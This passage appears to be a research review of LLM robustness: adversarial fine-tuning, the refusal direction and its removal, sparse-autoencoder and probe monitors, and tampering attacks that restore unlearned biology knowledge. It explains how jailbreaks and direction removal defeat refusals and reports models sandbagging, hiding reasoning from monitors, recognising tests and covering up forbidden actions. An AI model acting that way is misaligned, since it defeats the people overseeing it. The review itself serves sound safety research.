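Where a provider sells fine-tuning, an outsider can run a cruder version of adversarial training. They collect prompts that succeed in a text-based attack such as PAIR, write a refusal for each, and mix in ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. The provider fine-tunes the model on this data and gives them access to the new version, which they attack again. They can choose the training examples, but they cannot choose the loss or perturb the model's activations at particular layers.

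The refusal-training column for Llama-3-8B gives a rough idea of what an outsider could expect from fine-tuning on text. Without any disturbances to the activations, GCG's success rate fell substantially, from 19.7% to 3.9%, but PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. An outsider might get worse results because a fine-tuning service may not let them choose a loss that pushes the model away from harmful replies, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They might also get better results, since they could train on the prompts that PAIR had found, while Sheshadri and colleagues used plain requests.

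The larger problem is keeping the attacks up to date. R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 256 attacked examples each, or 512,000 in total. At PAIR's limit of 90 queries per request, an outsider would need up to 46 million queries to match that, plus a new fine-tuning job after each update. In practice, they could run only a few rounds with a few thousand prompts. That is close to training on a fixed set of attacks, which did not protect the models trained with StruQ and MetaSecAlign in the October 2025 test.

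A remote service that offered gradients would restore some parts of the method directly and others only with extra features:

| Part of the method | Fine-tuning through an API | Remote service with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the examples | yes | yes |
| Choosing the loss | no | yes, if the service accepts custom losses |
| Finding a disturbance by gradient | no | yes |
| Adding the disturbance at chosen layers | no | only if users can edit activations |
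| Updating the weights with the disturbance in place | no | only if the service applies and stores the updates |
| Comparing activations with the original model's, as in Circuit Breakers | no | only if losses can use activations |

Gradients with respect to the embeddings or activations would be enough to find disturbances and measure how easily they break the model. To repair the model, the service would also have to train it. LoRA makes this fairly practical, because the provider could leave the original weights unchanged and store a small adapter for each researcher. Researchers would never need a copy of the weights or the adapter.

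Compute was a minor obstacle in the published experiments. Apart from R2D2, all of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs fitted on a single GPU and took less than 12 hours. But the models in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters, and even among those, the right layers to disturb and the right size of disturbance varied. An outsider working on a much larger closed model would need many training runs on the provider's machines to find these settings again.

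## The refusal direction and what internals explain about robustness

Adversarial training can make a model refuse more reliably without anyone learning why it refused or complied. Suppose a model refuses "How do I pick a lock?" but answers a close variant. A useful explanation would identify the difference that mattered precisely enough to predict how the model will respond to a third version.

### Explanations from outputs alone

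A researcher with an ordinary account can change the prompt and compare the replies. Xhonneux and colleagues found this way that some adversarially trained models refused commands but accepted polite questions. But close variants of a prompt usually differ in several ways at once. For example, a multiple-choice version of a question about lock picking is longer, reads like an exam, contains the correct answer and asks for only a letter. Testing every combination of these four features takes 16 prompts, and each prompt needs many runs because the replies are random. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) names the forced letter as the cause in its title and looks for evidence in the activations as well as the replies.

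Comparing replies also assumes that the model treats test prompts like real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what an evaluation is meant to test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests could therefore help rank models, but something present only in the test may have caused a given reply.

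The researcher could also ask the model why it refused, but the answer is more generated text and need not match the computation that produced the refusal. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that Claude did arithmetic by working out an approximate and a final answer in parallel, but described a different method when asked. Claude could also produce plausible but invalid arguments to agree with a user. A model that says it refused "because this could help a burglar" may only be giving the reason a person would give.

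Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is better evidence, because the answer can depend on it. However, the large companies withhold the raw text from customers, and a model may do the reasoning that determines its answer without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

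### Two averages and a direction

The best-known explanation of refusal from internals comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. Then they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

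r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

The activations for a single prompt reflect its topic, length, wording and much else. Most of this averages out over 128 prompts, leaving whatever differs systematically between the harmful and harmless sets. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the average might be (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, −2) for harmless ones, so the difference *r* is (4, 3).

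At this point *r* is only known to correlate with harmful prompts. If the harmful prompts were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, *r* might track grammar rather than harm. Even a direction that tracked harm perfectly might have no effect on the reply, because later layers might not use it.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. In the toy model, adding *r* to the harmless average gives (5, 1), the harmful average. If the direction affects refusal, adding it should make a language model refuse harmless requests, and it did. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

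They also ran the opposite test, removing the part of an activation that lies along *r* and keeping the perpendicular part. For the activation (6, 2), the part along *r* is (4.8, 3.6), so removing it leaves (1.2, −1.6). With the direction removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Together, the two tests are evidence that the direction was sufficient and necessary for refusal on these prompts.

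Damaging a model could also stop it from refusing, so the researchers checked whether removing the direction harmed its other abilities. Llama-3-70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the removal and 79.8% after. But TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. The TruthfulQA questions cover misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

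The word "single" in the title is too strong for some of the models. With the direction removed, Llama-2-70B gave harmful replies to 62.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. A system prompt made little difference for Qwen models. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that the finding may not extend to larger proprietary models.

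### Why a suffix changes the answer

The refusal direction partly answers the question about close variants. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions, each alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine between the last activation and the refusal direction. The cosine was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of a harmless instruction with the adversarial suffix.

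They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to a later one. These heads normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mostly on the suffix. This explanation would be hard to reach from outputs, because both suffixes look like gibberish and the replies show only that one of them works. But the analysis covers only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

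*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the same cosine to compare multiple-choice and open-ended questions on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also adds and removes the refusal direction to check that this direction controls refusal in both formats.

Anthropic's work on Claude suggests another reason a model may fail to refuse. Inc. Russia reports that once Claude had started a sentence, features for grammatical coherence pushed it to finish before it could refuse, even if its safety mechanism had already detected the problem. This is consistent with the success of attacks such as GCG, which try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

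### Several directions and one control knob

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some involved unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others involved requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that it has a body. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

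However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests rose together. This may be because the directions overlap. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is high. Moving an activation 100 units along one direction also moves it 50 units along another at that angle. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

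Removing a direction showed a larger difference. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals more broadly.

Other researchers have found more structure on the safety side alone. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients in 2025 to search for more directions that control refusal. They found cones of them, in which any mixture of certain basic directions with positive weights also controlled refusal. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a harmfulness direction, read at the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, read after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request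 as harmful, so a monitor that reads harmfulness might catch jailbreaks that have already defeated refusal.

The geometry also depends on training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the refusal direction in a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, to the loss on the first token of its training refusals. If most refusals start with the same words, their gradients push the activations in similar directions. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values of a matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02, while three equal values give 3. Training on refusals with varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove. This requires only different training text, but it would mainly matter for open-weight models, since removing a direction requires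 access to the internals.

Latent adversarial training changes how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), two components accounted for about 75% of the variance in the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, more than in the comparison models. The trained model held up better when refusal directions taken from other models were removed. But removing its own direction weakened it more than the same test weakened models given ordinary refusal training or trained with perturbed embeddings. A method that helps against text attacks can therefore leave refusal more vulnerable to someone who has the weights. The study used only one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts.

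### From an explanation to a repair

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, used both outputs and internals to find out why reasoning models often refuse less than the models they came from. A version of Llama-3-8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful replies to 33% of JailbreakBench requests. Adding example refusals to the prompt cut this to 17%, so training had not erased the model's ability to refuse. The added examples also lowered its score on school mathematics from 88% to 77%.

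The researchers suspected that reasoning was suppressing refusal. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, and removed the weights that scored high on reasoning problems but not on safety examples. Harmful replies became clearly less common, whereas randomly removing 20% of the neurons had no such effect. This supports their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a model that reasons badly may write less harmful text simply because its answers are worse. They also built the safety examples from AdvBench, one of the two test sets.

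Their repair, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA adapters to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. A second loss keeps the full model's activations on reasoning problems close to the original. They report better safety on four reasoning models with no loss of reasoning performance. The method needs gradients to train the adapters, though not to find the suppressed behaviour.

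A provider can also use a direction without retraining, by adding it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Joad and colleagues found that stronger steering also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) finds a more selective direction by comparing a model before and after defensive training. Adding the average change in activations to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made that model comply again. With moderate steering, the undefended model rarely refused harmless prompts, but at the strongest setting it refused about 21% of them.

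### Sparse autoencoders as a defence

Steering has side effects because each number in an activation plays a part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these concepts apart. It is a small network that turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every number is zero, and then reconstructs *h* from *z*:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), and h ≈ W₂z + b₂.

The function σ sets most entries to zero. Each position in *z* is a feature, and the network is trained to reconstruct *h* with as few active features as possible. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare kinds of refusal and found a core of shared features plus others specific to a topic or style. This core helps explain why their 11 directions had such similar effects.

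In February 2026, Assogba and colleagues proposed a jailbreak defence that uses existing sparse autoencoders. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. For example, the request "How do I pick a lock?" might appear alone or inside a long role-play. CC-Delta averages the features over the request's six words and question mark in each setting, and the difference between the two averages shows what the role-play changed. Because the words are identical, the comparison removes much of the variation due to topic.

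The researchers tested each feature with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for a consistent shift without assuming a bell curve. They corrected for the number of tests because even the smallest autoencoder in the study has about 65,000 features, and at the usual 5% level chance alone would have produced about 3,250 false discoveries. They also dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflected the template. They ranked the remaining features by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and the defence pushes the top ones back towards their values without the jailbreak.

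The study used 808 harmful requests, half for training and half for testing, with 12 fixed jailbreaks and PAIR. The training data included five of the jailbreaks, giving 2,020 pairs. All five wrap the request in a template, while six of the unseen ones reword it. The researchers used the same four models as in their tests of LAT and Circuit Breakers, and compared the defence with steering on ordinary activations.

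CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than ordinary steering on all four models, including against unseen jailbreaks and PAIR. It preserved knowledge, instruction-following or fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods made the model about equally safe, but CC-Delta left it much more useful. CC-Delta could also reduce harmful replies to PAIR more than OpenAI's moderation filter did.

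The defence still made the models worse at following instructions, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Good protection often took tens to hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts with a handful had disappointing results. When the researchers tested the comparison of identical words and the statistical filtering separately on Llama, both proved necessary.

The finished defence is simpler than the method that finds it. Reconstruction is linear apart from a constant, so shifting a fixed set of features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector *v* to the activation:

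h′ = h + v.

The provider doesn't need to run the autoencoder for each token, so CC-Delta is ordinary steering with a better-chosen direction. Anyone with the weights could subtract *v* again, so the defence suits a provider that keeps its model closed. PAIR isn't designed around this defence, so the result is weaker evidence than a test like the one Nasr and colleagues ran would provide.

### Probes and monitors that read activations

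A monitor leaves the activations unchanged and raises an alarm when they look suspicious. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces with a toy model of three neurons. If thinking of cats in various contexts gives average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those numbers define a cat direction. In general, a probe computes

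score = w · h + b,

where *w* is a direction learned from labelled examples and *b* sets the threshold. If the score is above zero, the monitor flags the text. With 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes 4,096 multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the model itself needs for one token. A separate filter model would have to read the whole conversation again.

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare enough. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,090 alarms, only 90 of them correct. It would be more useful for choosing conversations for a slower check than for blocking them. Attackers could also use each block as feedback, as Davies and colleagues did to get past commercial filters.

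A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which instead turn an activation into a written description. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original.

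Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognised the test, though Claude never wrote this down. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't produce such descriptions indiscriminately, but benchmark problems look different from ordinary chats, and the tool might partly be describing that difference. Researchers have also used these autoencoders to look for behaviours that other researchers had planted in a model.

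The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention details that aren't in the conversation, such as a white jacket nobody described. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but an invented account of the model's reasoning would be much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

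Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What needs gradients

Many of these methods need only activations, or activations and a way to edit them. Others need gradients only to build a tool, such as the Jacobian lens, that then works without them. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here show how small changes to an activation affect the model's later computation. Researchers average these tables over many token positions, which takes backward passes, but the finished lens is one matrix per layer.

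Some positions give very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns to discard the groups with poor results. The result is still one matrix per layer.

| Method | What building it takes | What using it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | activations | editing activations |
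| Linear probe | activations and labels | activations |
| CC-Delta (Assogba and colleagues) | activations and a sparse autoencoder | editing activations |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | activations and two trainable copies of the model | activations |
| Jacobian lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey) | gradients through the model | activations |
| Cones of refusal directions (Wollschläger and colleagues) | gradients through the model | editing activations |
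| SafeReAct (Li and colleagues) | activations, pruning and gradients through the model | the trained adapters |

Training a sparse autoencoder also takes gradients, but only through the autoencoder, so anyone with enough activations can compute them without the model's weights. An outsider who could read and edit activations remotely could therefore repeat the refusal-direction experiments and test CC-Delta, even if the provider offered no gradients.

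### Giving up on a complete account

None of these tools comes close to fully explaining a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full explanation, by breaking models into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company increasingly needed to investigate real misbehaviour, including cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

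Sparse autoencoders had been one of the main hopes for a complete account. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Attempts to use features for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. CC-Delta is an exception because it outperformed ordinary steering, and it did so without anyone needing to know what the features meant.

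Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his work, quotes his preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The commentary calls the work important but warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Knowing each neuron's main job would not by itself explain how thousands of them combine to produce a particular refusal.

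## Tampering with a model to estimate its worst behaviour

Nobody can yet determine everything a model might do from its internals, so evaluators still look for its worst behaviour by attacking it. Prompting can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst reply so far. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with a cooking assistant and two test questions: how to get French fries out of a deep fryer, and how to get a cake out of the oven. If the tester says that the kitchen has no utensils, one of the answers may be dangerous (use your fingers). If the tester adds that there are no gloves either, both may be. The measured risk then rises from 50% to 100% although the model is the same. With a longer list of questions, there could always be a worse prompt that nobody has tried.

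Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrow an approach from engineering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Engineers don't know the heaviest load a building will ever carry, so they design it to withstand several times the load they expect. Similarly, an evaluator can change a model's activations or weights to put it under more stress than its users can. Che and colleagues call this model tampering. If the model stays harmless even then, users probably can't make it harmful with a prompt.

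Tampering with a model is only loosely comparable to load-testing a beam. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold two, but a prompt isn't a smaller amount of fine-tuning. Attacks on the embeddings come closest to the beam test. Every ten-token prefix corresponds to one list of ten embeddings, so the worst possible list is at least as bad as the worst prefix. But real attacks limit the size of the change, and their searches may miss the worst list. Fine-tuning lacks even this partial guarantee. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. Tampering might still give a useful estimate, but that has to be tested by experiment.

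### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. One was the rerouting loss from Circuit Breakers. Another, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. They kept eight versions from each training run and added one that TAR's developers had released, for 65 models in all.

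They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing gives about 25%. To compare the methods, they calculated

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in usefulness) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing),

where usefulness is a weighted average of three general tests. With rerouting, accuracy fell by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01. Accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.45 before reaching the level of guessing, so the score is 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. A perfect method would score 1.

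Five of the eleven attacks changed only the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR, a perplexity-guided search, and a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks disturbed the embeddings, disturbed the activations at one layer, removed some of the weights, fine-tuned the model on harmless text, or fine-tuned it in one of two ways to restore the knowledge. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't succeed by planting the answer to a particular one. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each method.

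| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
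| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that rerouting had worked almost perfectly, but tampering brought back nearly all of the lost accuracy. TAR was the only method that withstood tampering, but its model scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original, so it was nearly useless for conversation.

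The reversal was also quick, taking no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning according to Che and colleagues. Their appendix lists some attacks that ran for up to 50 steps, but a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tampering also took far less searching than GCG.

### Did fine-tuning uncover the knowledge or teach it?

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning recovers knowledge of hazardous biology that the model had all along. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models on harmless data that doesn't contain the forgotten material, and the material tends to come back anyway. A model that had never seen the material shouldn't recover it this way. If fine-tuning instead taught the model the biology again, its success would reveal nothing about what a prompt could draw out.

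*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the weights of networks whose knowledge consists of logical clauses. Erasing a clause moves the weights in some direction. Later fine-tuning on unrelated clauses consistently moved them along that line, whereas random movement would have been nearly perpendicular to it. This suggests that fine-tuning was undoing the erasure.

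Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the methods tested withstood fine-tuning, and nearly all of the WMDP-Bio performance returned after 200 steps. The paper proposes that providers selling fine-tuning store the weight change that produced the unlearning and reapply it after each customer's fine-tuning. This takes little compute, but it works only while the provider controls the weights.

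Developers of defences often report that their models resist adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that other teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

### What the numbers mean for a model behind an API

Che and colleagues tabulated the results, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and looked for a few patterns that could be combined in different amounts to reproduce the rows. Three patterns, or principal components, explained 89% of the variation. Three would have explained about 27% if the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. An evaluator of a closed model could therefore run a few well-chosen attacks and get a fair idea of how well the others would work.

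That is weaker support for using tampering to predict prompts. The input attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks mostly correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the input attacks. The analysis also doesn't seem to have put the attacks on a common scale. If it didn't, the attacks whose results varied most, probably the fine-tuning attacks, would count most. The 89% may partly be a result of five attacks being near-duplicates and a few others dominating the rest.

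The most quoted result is that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. A company that wants to offer a model only through an API could try brief fine-tuning first. If fine-tuning fails to bring out any hazardous knowledge, prompt attacks like these five would probably fail too. If it succeeds, the company learns that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a customer could extract it. For the rerouted model in the table, prompts reached 28% and tampering reached 66%. The best possible prompt might score anywhere between the two, or higher.

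The true rate of exceptions could also be higher than the one in 65 observed. If the models were independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 7%, but nearly all of them come from eight training runs, so the uncertainty is larger. The original Llama model, which wasn't among the 65, would have been another exception, since a prompt raised its accuracy to 75% and tampering raised it only to 71%.

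In a harder test, staff from the UK AI Security Institute ran a proprietary attack that the other researchers couldn't see, which made it a reasonable stand-in for an attack that nobody has published yet. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. That is still a high rate, but the number of exceptions rose from one to five with an unfamiliar attack, which is the kind a safety margin is meant to cover.

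Tampering was less informative when the task changed as well as the attack. The success of tampering on WMDP-Bio didn't strongly predict how models did on the institute's own test of hazardous biology. A company that wants to know about a particular danger would have to run its tampering tests on that danger.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering results help predict the result of the worst input attack. They fitted a linear regression to the results of a few attacks and tested it on models from an unlearning method excluded from the fit. With four attacks as predictors, the best combination of input attacks scored 0.77, and the best combination that could include tampering scored 0.83. The scores are labelled as correlations (*r*) in the main text but as *R*², the share of variation explained, in the appendix. Either way, allowing tampering attacks cuts the unexplained share by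 about a quarter, from 0.41 to 0.31 if the scores are *r* and from 0.23 to 0.17 if they are *R*².

Some of that gain could be luck, because each figure is the best result over all combinations of four predictors. There are five ways to choose four attacks from the five input attacks, but 330 ways once the six tampering attacks are added, so the larger pool is more likely to contain a combination that fits well by chance. Tampering results also didn't consistently help to predict the average input attack, which other input attacks predicted best. For someone testing a closed model, the gain is modest and limited to estimates of the worst case.

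### Jailbreaks and conversations

Suppressed knowledge and refusal are different problems, and there is less evidence on refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on every model except the compliant one. But they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of input attacks, and nine models are too few to show whether one exists.

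They then tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that holds a conversation with the model over several turns. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's success, but fine-tuning generally did no better than Cascade. This matters for closed models because their customers can also attack over several turns. The comparison was somewhat unfair to tampering, since the fine-tuned models were tested over only one turn. An evaluator could fine-tune a model and then attack it over several turns, which would probably give a higher estimate.

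A tampering test can also overestimate the risk by exposing weaknesses that no prompt can reach. A company that treated every such weakness as a real risk might withhold a model that was safe behind its API, or damage it with unnecessary safety training. Che and colleagues acknowledge that input attacks and tampering may work through different mechanisms. All of their models also derive from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

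One experiment on larger models shows that training can reveal behaviour that a prompt could trigger but testers' prompts had missed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team fine-tuned five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and some of these versions did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team without the password had to work out which ones. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, it classified only one of the five correctly.

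When the blue team could also train the models, a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The password would have done the same, so the ability that fine-tuning revealed could also be reached through the input. But the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. Training on examples from other tests didn't work, so an evaluator who doesn't know which ability a model is hiding might miss it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons.

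### TamperBench and larger models

Results on tampering are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks, settings and measures. A defence can look strong simply because the attack was badly tuned. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this with a common set of nine attacks, and search over 40 settings for each attack on each model. They score replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which rewards specific and convincing help as well as compliance.

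An attack counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search tends to select attacks that badly damage the model's abilities. In one case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to any request, but its answers are of little use.

All 21 models in the main comparison, which had up to 8 billion parameters, scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Five of them had extra defences, including latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Careful tuning helped against a weakened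 attack. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or more for every defence they tuned.

In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to tampering than smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. A second attack on Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, almost the same as on the smaller model. These tests don't show that Che and colleagues' inference holds for larger models, though, because TamperBench doesn't compare tampering with prompt attacks.

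The results suggest a limit to that inference. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90, and Circuit Breakers didn't lower the score for Llama-3-8B, though in its developers' tests it had blocked most of the jailbreaks that worked on that model. If tampering can make almost any model comply, a high score after tampering doesn't show whether a model resists prompts well. Used as a cautious estimate of how often a model might be jailbroken through an API, the score would nearly always be very high.

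### Refusal and ability

Tampering is more useful for estimating what a model could do if it didn't refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used it this way at OpenAI before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The original model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored above the human experts.

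On OpenAI's other biology tests, the tampered model generally did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. It was only an estimate of the worst case, since a more inventive attacker might have got further, but refusals didn't hide the model's abilities. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running such tests before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat these tests as a necessary step.

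Wallace and colleagues applied the same reasoning to o3, a closed model behind an API. They tested a version that complied with every request, as an upper estimate of what someone could get from o3 with jailbreaks. This test estimates how much harm would follow if the refusals broke, not how hard they are to break. If that harm is low enough, the company doesn't have to rely on its refusals.

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) proposes that a safety case for a closed model, a structured argument that it is safe enough to deploy, could be based on the model's resistance to brief fine-tuning. Current evidence suggests that a model whose dangerous knowledge was suppressed after training would rarely pass such a test without losing much of its usefulness, though one that never learned the material has a better chance. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues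 cite work in which developers removed whole areas of science from the training data, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

Even those models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model served through an API with web search could find such a text itself, so fine-tuning tests without the text would underestimate what a customer could get from the model.

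## AuditBench: finding hidden behaviours with and without internals

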